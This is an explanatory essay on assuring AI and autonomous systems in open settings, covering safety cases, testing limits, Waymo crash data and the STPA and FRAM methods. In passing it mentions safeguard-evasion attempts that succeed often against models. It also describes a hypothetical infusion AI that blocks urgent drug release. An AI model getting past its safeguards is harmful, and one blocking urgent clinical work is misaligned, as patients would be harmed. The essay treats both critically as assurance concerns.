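# Assuring AI systems in open settings: safety, privacy, equity and accountability

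## What is safety assurance, and what makes a setting open?

Safety assurance is the work of giving other people good reason to believe that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Assurance in general covers any activity that gives justified confidence in a claim about a system, including claims about accuracy or cost, while safety assurance deals with claims about harm. The people who need this confidence are seldom the people who built the system. A regulator deciding whether to license a reactor, or a passenger deciding whether to get into a driverless car, can't take the system apart and check it, so they depend on what its builders can show them.

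Engineers developed most of the vocabulary of safety assurance in nuclear power, defence, oil and the railways, well before anyone applied it to artificial intelligence. Much of it carries over, but engineers in those industries could usually describe where their machines would operate, while many AI systems now work in places that nobody can describe in full.

### Hazard, risk and "safe enough"

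A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm in some conditions. A wet floor is a hazard even if nobody ever crosses it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), better known as Defence Standard 00-56, defines risk as the combination of how likely harm is and how severe it would be. The same wet floor therefore carries more risk in a care home than in a locked warehouse. The standard's definition of harm includes psychological injury, which matters for systems such as chatbots. Residual risk is the risk that remains after someone has applied controls, such as the risk that a person will slip on the wet floor despite a warning sign.

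Some residual risk nearly always remains, so "safe" cannot mean free of risk. The Ministry defines it as freedom from "unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm". Haddon-Cave, the judge who investigated the loss of a Royal Air Force aircraft and its crew of 14, therefore holds that engineers should stop arguing that the system is safe and argue instead that the risks are controlled (*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, 2017).

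British practice decides how much control is enough with a test called "as low as reasonably practicable". Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, trace it to a 1949 court case over the death of a National Coal Board employee. An operator must keep reducing a risk unless the cost of the next reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The word "grossly" is deliberate, because it means the operator must still take a measure that costs somewhat more than it gains. This weighing applies only to risks between two levels. Society will not tolerate a risk above the upper level, whatever it costs to reduce, and a risk below the lower level is small enough to leave alone. Some people reject the test on ethical grounds, because it implies that certain preventable accidents are acceptable. Critics made that complaint when Britain's railways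 did not install automatic train protection across the network, after a British Rail analysis had put the costs far above the benefits.

Reliability is different from safety. A reliable system does its specified job every time. A garage door that closes at ten o'clock every night is reliable, but one night it may close on a child. A car that won't start is unreliable, but it poses little danger sitting in the driveway. The Ministry of Defence warns contractors that a normal function that was harmless in one setting can become hazardous when somebody moves the system to another, even if no part has broken. Writing about driverless vehicles in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*, Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019) point out that a system can pass every check against its specification and still fail to do what people wanted, because the specification never captured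 all they meant (a shortfall known as the semantic gap).

Safety work protects the surroundings from the system, while security work protects the system from its surroundings, usually from an adversary (Khlaaf, 2023, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*). A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine to an honest user has a safety problem even if no one has tampered with it. A security failure can also create a safety hazard, as when someone breaks into a car's software and disables the brakes.

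Khlaaf also criticises AI researchers who equate safety with alignment, which means making a system's goals and behaviour match human values. To a safety engineer, matching what people want is a requirement like any other, and a system that meets its requirements can still hurt people because the intention itself may be harmful.

### Claim, argument, evidence

The usual way to make all this explicit is to write a safety case. In an often-quoted definition, Defence Standard 00-56 describes a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". Together, the argument and evidence must make "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a product, service or system "is safe for a given application in a given environment". A vehicle's safety case must therefore be written for a particular job in a particular place.

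A safety case has three parts: a claim, an argument and evidence. An invented example, for a small driverless shuttle that carries visitors around the grounds of a hospital, fits in four lines:

- Claim: the shuttle is acceptably safe to carry visitors on the hospital's ring road, in daylight, at up to 15 km/h.
- Argument: the worst hazard is driving into someone on foot; the shuttle detects people 20 metres ahead and can stop within 7, so it will stop in time.
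- Direct evidence: in 1,000 track trials with adult-sized and child-sized dummies standing in plain view, it stopped short every time.
- Backing evidence: the trials used the same software, brakes and passenger load as the shuttle in service.

The distinction between direct and backing evidence comes from *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001), which describes draft British requirements for air traffic software. Direct evidence bears on the claim itself, and backing evidence gives a reason to trust the direct evidence. Neither has to come from a test. Under the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a procedure for its own project teams, historical records, analysis and expert judgement also count.

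The argument is the easiest part to leave out, but without it nothing connects the thousand trials to the safety claim. It also gives critics specific assumptions to challenge. For example, a visitor might step out from behind a parked ambulance three metres ahead of the shuttle. The argument relies on detection at 20 metres, and the trials used only dummies standing in plain view, so another thousand like them would not help. The Ministry calls such a finding counter-evidence and requires contractors to do engineering work capable of uncovering it. The shuttle's builders would then have to slow it down beside parked vehicles, get the hospital to ban parking on the ring road, or narrow the claim.

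Real safety cases contain many such claims, with lower ones supporting higher ones, and engineers often draw them as diagrams. The document that a regulator reads is a summary of the case, called the safety case report. The case itself is supposed to begin while the system is still a concept and continue until its owners scrap it.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think that AI companies have mostly missed this last point. Interest in safety cases for the most capable AI models has grown quickly since 2024, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written them into their safety frameworks. But Feakins and colleagues find that these cases tend to start when the model already exists, and to justify releasing it because testers found nothing wrong. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are fit to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout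 development, with test flights as a supplement.

### From Windscale to goal-based regulation

Safety cases came out of the British nuclear industry. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (2025), the British government built two reactors at Windscale, in the north-west of England, to make plutonium for defence, and the first began operating in 1950. In 1957 one of them caught fire. Parliament responded with the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959, which it revised in 1965, and historians of the method usually date the first formal safety cases to that year. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, the new inspectorate at first oversaw only civilian power production, so the 1959 act did not apply to Windscale.

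Other industries followed, generally after disasters of their own. On 6 July 1988 an explosion on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, led to the deaths of 167 people. The public inquiry under Lord Cullen made 106 recommendations. Thompson and Taylor (2018), in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, point out that the first was to require operators to submit a safety case for each installation. The railways adopted safety cases after a fire at King's Cross underground station in 1987 and a train crash at Clapham in 1988, and because privatisation split the railway among separate companies that then had to show one another they were safe. The UK Government's *Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994* came into force that February. A later UK Government review records that ministers replaced the regime with a similar requirement for a safety management system. High-rise housing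 is the most recent sector to adopt safety cases, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in London in 2017.

As safety cases spread, regulators also changed how they wrote their demands. Under rule-based (or prescriptive) regulation, the regulator tells a company what to do, whereas under goal-based regulation it tells the company what to achieve. In an example from Penny and colleagues, a rule-based regulator orders the owner of a cliff to put a rail one metre high along the edge. A goal-based regulator orders the owner to stop people falling off, and leaves the method open. Somebody then has to show that the chosen method works, which they do in a safety case.

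Their objections to the rail each apply with some force to AI. An owner who has installed the rail has done everything the rule demands, so when somebody climbs over it and falls, the rule and the officials who wrote it seem to be at fault, although the owner is legally responsible for safety. Rules are also based on past experience, so they can be useless or even dangerous for a new kind of design. And they preserve the best engineering practice of the year they were written, so eventually a company cannot adopt a better method without breaking them. For example, a detailed rulebook written for chatbots in 2020 would describe a different technology from today's.

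This freedom makes compliance harder to check, because judging a safety argument takes more expertise than measuring a rail. Sujan and colleagues found that in many of the industries they reviewed, nobody had clearly defined what an acceptable safety case looks like. A badly run regime can also decay into paperwork, as critics have long complained. The choice is less stark than the cliff example suggests, though. The UK Government's *Goals-based and rules-based approaches to regulation* finds that pure versions of either approach are rare, and that regulators commonly attach guidelines to goals and exceptions to rules, but regimes still differ in emphasis. When the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, offshore safety in the United States rested on prescriptive rules. Paterson's *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety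 Offshore* starts from the calls that followed for something closer to the British system.

### The cage, the taxi and the chatbot

Every safety case specifies an operating environment, but an open context is one that nobody can fully specify in advance and that keeps changing. Poddey and colleagues, who work on driverless vehicles at the engineering company Bosch, stress both properties. A public street contains endlessly many features and interactions, so no description of it is complete, and more keep appearing after the vehicle goes on sale.

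Engineers respond by defining a system's operational design domain, the set of conditions in which its makers intend it to work, such as types of road, weather and hours of the day. The hospital shuttle's domain was the ring road in daylight at 15 km/h. Khlaaf's reason for stating the domain is to give people a definite reference when they look for hazards.

How much the boundary achieves depends on what lies inside it. A welding robot in a factory, for example, works inside a steel cage whose gate cuts the power when it opens. The lighting is constant, the parts arrive in known positions, and the only person who comes within reach is a technician who has opened the gate. The cage is a closed domain, so an engineer can write down nearly everything that might happen inside it.

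The operator of a driverless taxi can also define its domain fairly precisely, for example by limiting it to certain districts and speeds and excluding snow. But the context within those limits is still open. On a dry afternoon, the car may meet a mattress in the road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and by next summer it may meet a kind of scooter that does not exist yet. Even which features of the street matter depends on the car's design. Poddey and colleagues observe that metal structures may matter to a car that uses radar, while heat radiation may not. No single list of features would therefore serve every vehicle. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how a self-driving Uber car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and how the robotaxi company Cruise had to suspend its San Francisco service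 in 2023 after a series of injuries to pedestrians. Defining the domain is still useful, because an operator can shrink it after an accident and a car can pull over when snow begins to fall.

The setting of a public chatbot has hardly any boundary. The chatbot runs on a general-purpose model, which its developers built without one final use in mind. One user might want a recipe, another might describe chest pain, and another might be a fourteen-year-old who wants somebody to talk to. Khlaaf argues that without a boundary, the risks of such models are intractable to evaluate because there are too many applications, and proposes that developers define operational design domains for them anyway. That looks feasible for some products, such as an insurer's tool that uses the model only to sort claims forms. It looks harder for a public chatbot, because users can type whatever they like despite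 the terms of use.

### The people around the machine

In practice, the system being assured is nearly always sociotechnical, meaning that it includes a technology and the people, organisations and rules that shape what the technology does. For example, safety at a railway level crossing depends on the barrier and lights, but also on the signaller, the timetable, the drivers' patience and the fine for going round the barrier. If the wait gets longer, more drivers will risk it, even though the equipment has not changed. The Ministry of Defence allows for this by counting personnel and procedures among the possible elements of a system.

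Once people are part of the system, they bring concerns of their own, and physical safety is only one of them.

Privacy here means that people are protected from others collecting, inferring or passing on information about them in ways they could not expect or accept. A household with a smart electricity meter expects the supplier to use the readings for billing, but not to work out from them when the house is empty, let alone sell that information to an insurer.

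Equity is a distribution of benefits, risks and burdens that is fair to the groups affected, given the inequalities that already exist. Because of those inequalities, treating everyone identically can be unfair. For example, a bus company that closes its ticket counters and sells only through a phone app treats every passenger identically, but those without a smartphone, many of them old or poor, can no longer buy a ticket.

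Accountability is a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to others who can impose consequences. A restaurant owner is accountable to the hygiene inspector, who can demand to know why the chicken was warm and close the kitchen. In British defence projects, the duty falls on named individuals with the power to make safety decisions, and only they may judge that a risk is low enough. Such a duty is hard to enforce without traceability, the ability to follow recorded links from a harm or a requirement back to the design choices, data, tests and people behind it. For example, the inspector may be unable to find out why the chicken was warm if nobody recorded the fridge's temperature.

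These concerns can conflict in the case of the driverless taxi. A passenger in a wheelchair wants it to stop right at the kerb, while the cyclist behind wants it to keep out of the cycle lane. A resident objects to its cameras filming the front door, but the family of an injured pedestrian will want all the footage. Some of these wishes involve a trade-off, meaning that no available option improves one without worsening another. Habli and colleagues designed their BIG argument, with an ethics component called PRAISE, to include such conflicts in the safety case. Whatever form the argument takes, it has to hold in situations that nobody can list in full and for people who want different things from the same machine.

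## Why can testing alone not show that a system is safe?

The hospital shuttle's 1,000 track trials without a collision do not show that it is safe. They tested only whether it would stop for a dummy in plain view, because that was all anyone had thought to specify. A thousand trials is also a small number when the failures that matter are rare. Running more trials would make rare failures easier to detect, but it would still test only that one situation.

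### The semantic gap

In every engineering project, the specification fails to capture some of what people want from the system. This shortfall is called the semantic gap, and engineers usually narrow it by reviewing requirements and running field trials. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons why the gap is harder to narrow for autonomous systems: the environment is complex and keeps changing, the system itself is complex, and people hand over decisions they used to make.

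*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) compares two roads on which a car's sensors find the same free space ahead. One is a highway with a queue in the right-hand lane. The other runs past a school just after lessons have ended, with a bus waiting on the left. A sensible driver slows down outside the school because a child may run out, but might not on a public holiday. To specify that behaviour, somebody has to think of school buses, timetables and holidays, and then of everything else at that level of detail.

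Designers often turn to machine learning because nobody can write down rules for recognising a child. The trouble comes back later, when they have to show that the behaviour the system has learned is the behaviour they wanted. Burton and colleagues describe a neural network that gives an 83% probability that part of a video frame contains a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, the probability falls to 26%, and the network favours a road sign instead. As for the decisions people hand over, a human driver will cross a solid white line to get round an obstacle without anyone having specified it. Once the machine drives, somebody must write down when breaking that rule is right. (The same three causes also make it harder to assign responsibility and legal liability after an accident.)

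One medical example is AI Clinician, an advisory system for treating sepsis in intensive care. It uses 48 variables from the electronic record to place a patient in one of 750 states, and recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The record leaves out some of what a doctor can see at the bedside, so the system may recommend more fluid for a patient who visibly has too much already.

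Safety engineers would call that a specification insufficiency, meaning that the system does what its designers asked, but they asked for the wrong thing or left something out. A performance insufficiency is a failure to meet a sound specification, as when the network mistakes a pedestrian for a road sign. Tests against the specification are good at finding performance insufficiencies, but they seldom find specification insufficiencies because the people who write the tests work from the same specification.

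AI Clinician was also hard to test. Treating patients on its advice and comparing them with patients on standard treatment could be dangerous, and doctors might refuse to follow the advice. Its developers therefore compared its recommendations with doctors' decisions in old records. They had to assume that doctors chose each dose from the patient's current measurements alone, when real doctors also consider the patient's history.

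This leaves doubt about how much confidence a safety claim deserves, which researchers call assurance uncertainty. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, take the idea from Simon Burton and Benjamin Herd, who trace it through three layers: an unpredictable environment, sensors that capture only part of it, and a system that draws conclusions from that partial data. Nolte and colleagues conclude that in an open context engineers can reduce this uncertainty but never eliminate it, so some residual risk always remains. They also think that people blame too much of the uncertainty on AI. Even a car that ran entirely on hand-written rules would encounter unexpected things, such as a mattress in the road.

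### The rule of three

Now suppose that the specification is perfect and only the number of trials matters. Let p be the chance that the system fails in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that fails often is unlikely to manage a long clean run, so a clean run counts against high values of p. By the usual standard of 95% confidence, it rules out every p that would have produced such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest p left standing satisfies

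(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a test record with no failures rules out a given failure rate only if we would have expected at least three failures at that rate.

The shuttle stopped in all 1,000 tests, so its builders can be 95% confident that it fails to stop at most about once in 333 times. If 200 people a day step into its path, a failure rate at that limit would still cause more than one collision every two days.

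In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. Crashes on American roads killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. To show that it is no deadlier than human drivers, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

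Those cars would also have to cause no deaths. If they do sometimes kill people, Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths. If the cars killed people at the same rate as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Safer cars would take longer, because they would cause fewer deaths to count. Injuries are far more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate.

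The problem extends beyond cars. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) argues that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones, and that everyday methods of checking do not scale up to provide it. Showing by testing that a system meets a target of one dangerous failure in a million operations requires three million trials without such a failure.

### What 271 million driverless miles show

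When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's 55 self-driving cars had driven 1.3 million miles. The project is now Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. According to Waymo's regularly updated data page, *Safety Impact*, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives 170.7 million for the end of 2025, so about 100 million of those miles came in six months. At that pace, it takes less than a year and a half to drive a distance that looked out of reach in 2016.

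Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion survives this, I think it is fair to say, almost intact.

They said that nobody could drive that far before releasing the cars to the public. Waymo gathered its miles by running a taxi service, so its first passengers rode before those miles had been driven.

To compare its cars with human drivers, Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports that American regulators require of every driverless-car operator. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage estimates from the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. People don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. It makes no such correction for serious injuries, which if anything works against Waymo. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

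On these terms, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, or about 183 where human drivers would have had 1,024. They had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, or about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. The count of 3 could rise, because Waymo lists a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the police report.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles, human benchmark |
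|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 |

These figures come from Waymo itself, but the company publishes the underlying data so that others can repeat the analysis. The benchmark is flawed because it cannot adjust for time of day and includes drunk drivers and old cars. An insurance study that Waymo carried out with the reinsurer Swiss Re addresses the problem of old cars. It found that Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than human drivers in recent models. Even if the true human injury rate were only half the benchmark, Waymo's would still be about 64% lower.

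The data are much weaker evidence about deaths. Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. At the national rate, about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would barely show that the cars are no deadlier than average. The low rate of serious crashes makes a low death rate plausible, though in principle a system could have few serious crashes but an unusually high share of fatal ones.

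The most encouraging evidence for new cities is that Waymo's injury rate (the table's third column) stays between 0.52 and 0.86 in all five cities, while the human rate varies more than threefold. But none of the five gets much snow, and every new city starts with few miles driven. Atlanta entered the analysis only with Waymo's June 2026 update. Waymo's cars have had no serious crashes there, but average local drivers would have had only about 1.9 over the same distance, so a fleet only as safe as those drivers would have had roughly a 15% chance of having none.

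Changes in software are harder still to judge, because Waymo pools the miles from all its releases. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an early comparison, at 7.1 million miles, that found 80% fewer injury crashes. The figure has hardly changed since, despite many updates, which suggests that Waymo's process for approving releases works. But the pooled figure cannot show whether the latest release is better or worse than the one before. Waymo decides on each release through a separate safety case and later uses the crash record to check that process.

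Philip Koopman, who writes on autonomous vehicle safety, argued in a December 2025 mailing-list post about the RAND calculation that safety involves more than a net failure rate. His reason was that a good average can hide negligent driving or a shift of risk from some people to others.

### When the next mile differs from the last

The rule of three assumes that the system stays the same, that future conditions resemble the tests, and that the outcomes of trials are independent of one another. AI systems in open settings tend to violate all three assumptions.

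Strictly speaking, a software update creates a new system and resets n to zero. Repeating every test after each update is impractical, so engineers divide the software into modules with fixed interfaces and recheck only the module they changed. Ullrich and colleagues find that this approach reaches its limits as modules come to depend on each other. In newer designs, for instance, a car's plan depends on what it predicts other drivers will do, and that prediction depends on the plan. The prediction and planning modules can then each pass their own checks but still produce bad driving together.

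Conditions can change while the software stays the same. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give the example of a car that learned to drive in France and then crosses into Germany. Some road signs are different. Others look the same, but engineers must check that they mean the same thing. They must also check that the signs are the same size, because a car reads a smaller sign later and has less time to react.

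Unrepresentative tests are perhaps the most common problem, and running more of them makes it worse because the results look more convincing. Suppose the shuttle always hits people who step out from behind an ambulance, and one in every 2,000 encounters is of this kind. With 200 encounters a day, it will hit somebody about every ten days. Trials on a track without an ambulance would not reveal this, however many were run.

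### Models without a setting

A driverless taxi is at least limited to a city, but a general-purpose model has no comparable limit on where it is used, so its developers have no set of conditions from which to draw a fair sample of tests.

McDermid and colleagues divide assurance into upstream and downstream work. Upstream assurance examines what a model can do, independently of any particular use. For example, testers might check whether it could help a beginner make a known biological weapon, or whether it could carry out a cyberattack unaided. Downstream assurance examines a product where people use it, to identify what could go wrong, who would be harmed, and which controls would prevent it.

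Upstream results are hard to interpret without a use in mind. McDermid and colleagues point to evaluations in which attempts to get round a model's safeguards succeeded tens of percent of the time, whereas a safety engineer might aim for one dangerous failure in a million operations. How serious this gap is depends on what the model is connected to. A humanoid robot's risks also depend on where it is used. In a care home, the main danger is that it will grip a frail person too hard. In a factory, it is more likely to injure a maintenance worker, and the best control may be a way to switch off its autonomy before anyone comes near. The test statistics also don't carry over directly to real use, because a malicious user looks for a prompt that works and repeats it, rather than sampling prompts at random.

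Downstream engineers have the opposite difficulty. For example, a shipping company might use a language model to plan voyages, an application McDermid and colleagues mention. Its engineers know that a route across a sandbank is a hazard. They can also run a hazard and operability study, a standard exercise in which they ask what would happen if each output were missing, unwanted, excessive or wrong. But they can't work out how often the model will produce such outputs, or why, because another company trained it and nobody can follow its reasoning through billions of parameters.

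Engineers might add a second model to check the routes. But if both models learned from the same data, they may make the same mistake at the same time, which is called a common mode failure. Only someone who knows how the models were made can say how likely that is. McDermid and colleagues want upstream developers to describe in general terms how their models fail, so that downstream engineers can work out the hazards for a ship or a hospital. They propose a modular safety case, in which an argument about the general-purpose model supports arguments about the specific application and the wider system.

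The proposal seems right, but McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that the translation step still needs research. Companies are deploying AI systems before that research is done. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) note in *What's Your Context* that general-purpose models are already used in clinical chat assistants and to explain the decisions of driverless cars, and that their development can be too complex for established methods, which were built around a specific context.

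### Arguing beyond the test record

One response is to stop assuming that the system will stay inside its operational design domain. SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), a method from the University of York, requires developers to argue that the system is safe both inside and outside that domain. They define the operating context, look for hazardous scenarios within it and show that the design deals with them. They must then argue that the system also stays safe when it leaves that context. The shuttle's builders, for example, would have to show that it detects when a storm makes the afternoon as dark as night, and that it then stops somewhere other than the ambulance entrance.

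This closes the gap for departures that a sensor can detect, such as darkness or snow. It helps less with a new kind of scooter, which can appear in daylight on a permitted road. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) quotes Burton and Herd, who call the environment of an autonomous system difficult, if not impossible, to model completely. Developers therefore cannot count on having anticipated the scooter.

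Another response is to model why failures happen, so that engineers can test causes instead of driving more miles. If they know that low sun washes out the camera image and that the detector then misses people in pale clothing, they can test that combination a thousand times in a week. It might take years to come up that often in ordinary driving. This saves time only for causes included in the model. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) concludes that developers will still need statistical arguments about the remaining failures, since nobody has good enough models of complex environments.

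*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) takes modelling further and proposes mathematical proofs that a system meets a safety specification. Such a proof holds relative to a model of the world, which need not be complete but should err on the side of caution where feasible. A proof that the shuttle will never hit anyone might assume that nobody on the site moves faster than a brisk walk, in which case it would not cover a child on a bicycle. The builders could instead assume that a cyclist may ride out at speed from behind any parked vehicle. The proof would then cover the child, but the shuttle would have to crawl past every parked car. A proof removes doubt about the calculation, but the semantic gap remains, because people still have to choose the assumptions and decide what counts as safe.

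Burton and colleagues describe a cruder remedy that most companies already use, which is to make the machine's task easier. Companies keep it to mapped districts, add overlapping sensors, or have it pull over when its confidence is low. These measures shrink the gap, but they require extra hardware and make the product less useful. Developers can relax them as evidence accumulates.

The remaining method, monitoring the system in use, is the only one that can discover something nobody imagined. Nolte and colleagues regard it as indispensable in an open context. When events contradict an assumption made during development, they say, the company must reassess the risk, update the system and, in severe cases, ground the fleet. But monitoring begins only after people are exposed, and the worst outcomes are too rare to give a timely warning. At its present crash rate and mileage, Waymo has roughly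 one serious-injury crash every six months. If an update doubled that rate, there would be about two in the next six months, which nobody could distinguish from bad luck. A doubling would be easier to detect in crashes that deploy an airbag, which would rise from about 29 to 58 in the same period. Near misses would show the change sooner still, but this helps only if somebody has the authority to take cars off the road before anyone is hurt.

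## How do people and organisations enter a safety analysis?

Tests of a driverless car cannot show whether anyone at the company has the authority to take it off the road. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a safety analysis method that covers companies, managers and regulators as well as machinery. It is based on the claim that accidents can happen even when no component has failed.

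NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, is a standard example. Most likely, the landing legs jolted as they unfolded, sensors in the legs registered the jolt, and the software treated this as touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The sensors behaved normally for their type, and the software met its requirements, but those requirements did not cover the jolt.

Leveson concludes that safety arises from how components interact, so engineers cannot establish it by checking each component separately. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They treat a model's scores for bias, robustness or alignment as properties of a component. They argue that a responsible developer needs to check these properties, but that doing so does not show that the system is safe.

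### Four steps on a hospital ward

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Leveson's method for finding hazards, treats safety as a control problem in which people and machines have to keep a system out of dangerous states. Suppose a hospital buys a tool that reads patients' pulse, blood pressure and blood test results, and alerts a nurse when a patient is likely to deteriorate in the next 12 hours.

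The analysts begin by naming the losses they want to prevent: a patient dying because treatment came too late, or being harmed by treatment they didn't need. They then name the hazards, which are states of the whole ward. One is that a patient is getting worse and nobody who could help knows it. Another is that the staff are busy with stable patients when someone else needs them. The analysts don't list the tool missing a patient as a hazard, because a missed alert does no harm if a nurse has already noticed that the patient is grey and confused.

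Next they draw the control structure, which records who can act on what and what information comes back.

| Controller | Actions | Information that comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Examines the patient, calls a doctor | The patient's condition, alerts from the tool |
| Ward manager | Sets staffing and the rules for answering alerts | Shift reports, incident forms |
| Vendor | Sets the alert threshold, updates the software | Alert logs, complaints |
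| Regulator | Approves, restricts or withdraws the tool | Incident reports, the vendor's studies |

Each controller acts on a belief about the thing being controlled, and the belief may be wrong or out of date.

In the third step, the analysts look for unsafe control actions. They ask of every action whether it could create a hazard in any of four ways:

- Nobody takes it: the nurse does not call a doctor to a patient who is getting worse.
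- Somebody takes it in the wrong circumstances: the manager removes a nurse from the night shift because the tool is watching the patients.
- It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order: the vendor changes the alert threshold before telling the ward.
- It stops too soon or goes on too long: the regulator stops collecting incident reports after a year, just before the hospital replaces its blood-testing machines.

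Finally, they write causal scenarios to explain why a sensible person would act this way. For the nurse, the reason may be the high proportion of false alerts. Suppose one patient in 50 deteriorates during a shift, and the tool flags 80% of those who do and 10% of those who don't. For every 50 patients, it will produce on average 0.8 correct alerts and 4.9 false ones, so about six alerts in seven are false. A nurse who has answered a dozen false alerts may well finish washing another patient before answering the next one.

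The vendor hears about false alerts every week because nurses complain about them. It doesn't hear about missed patients, because a missed patient produces no alert to complain about and the incident form goes to the ward manager. The vendor responds in good faith by raising the alert threshold. The complaints stop, but the tool misses more patients than before.

The remedies for this scenario lie outside the model. The hospital could send the vendor a monthly list of patients who deteriorated without an alert, and the contract could require the manager's consent to any change of threshold. Better still, according to Kroll and colleagues' account of Leveson's approach, is a redesign that eliminates the hazard. For example, a doctor could visit the five highest-risk patients on every shift, so that no nurse has to decide whether an alert justifies a call. (That would remove the hazard only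 for those five.)

STPA does not estimate how likely any scenario is. Leveson considers such probabilities unknowable, and avoiding them was one of her reasons for developing the approach. The hospital still needs ordinary tests to find out whether the tool catches 80% of deteriorating patients or 40%. Researchers have also long disputed whether adding controls makes a system safer. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that complexity itself causes accidents, in which case every added control may add risk. Leveson answers that controls help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the system and keep checking them against it.

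Kroll and colleagues favour the approach but leave open whether it needs changes for software that learns from examples. They also warn that an analysis is valid only within the boundary the analysts drew, and that a very detailed analysis can make people forget this. On the ward, analysts who left out the hospital's finance director might never ask who wanted fewer night nurses.

### How nurses adapt the rules

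A control structure drawn in an office tends to show how work is supposed to happen. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), developed by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, is meant to describe what people actually do. Hollnagel's premise is that success and failure both come from the way people constantly adjust their work to fit the time, staff and information they have. These adjustments usually go well but occasionally don't.

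A FRAM analyst divides the work into functions, such as "give the infusion", and describes each under six headings. For an infusion these might be:

- input: the order for the drug;
- output: the drug entering the patient's vein;
- precondition: a working line into the vein;
- resource: a pump and a nurse;
- control: the hospital's drug policy;
- time: every six hours.

The output of one function feeds into others, so variation can spread. Hollnagel calls it "resonance" when small variations in several functions combine into a large effect.

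In *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration*, Furniss, Nelson and colleagues (2020) applied the method to a 20-bed intensive care unit in the English Midlands. Clinicians and safety specialists met roughly monthly from September 2018 to May 2019, walked through the infusion process, and mapped 38 functions. They wanted to know how automation might help the unit.

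Officially, a doctor writes a prescription, a nurse prepares the drug, and another nurse checks it before the infusion starts. In an emergency, the doctor gives the order aloud and writes it up afterwards. When an infusion is about to run out and no doctor is free, the nurse may continue it and get the order later. Some patients are on 10 to 20 infusions at once, with too few lines, and some of the drugs cannot share a line. Nurses then decide which drug to give first, run some faster than normal to make room, and occasionally use an entry point in poor condition because waiting would be worse.

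Double checks vary just as much. Policy requires nurses to stay with their own patient, but also to go and check a colleague's infusion. Nurses resolve this conflict by judging the risk. A trainee giving a dangerous drug gets a methodical check. An experienced nurse giving a low-risk drug may get a quick confirmation, a check after the infusion has started, or no check at all.

An engineer who knew only the written procedure might build an AI system that refuses to release a drug until a prescription is in the record. Furniss and colleagues warn that this could be disastrous in an urgent case. Designers can still avoid such mistakes, since Ibrahim, Elkomy and colleagues (2026), in *Current status and future outlook of artificial intelligence and automation*, find that most AI-enabled infusion systems are prototypes. Designers of other hospital machines already use FRAM to avoid such mistakes.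 *Unwritten rules of healthcare assistance for robotic systems* describes a model of wound care, built from 28 observations, that is meant to help robots fit the way staff actually work.

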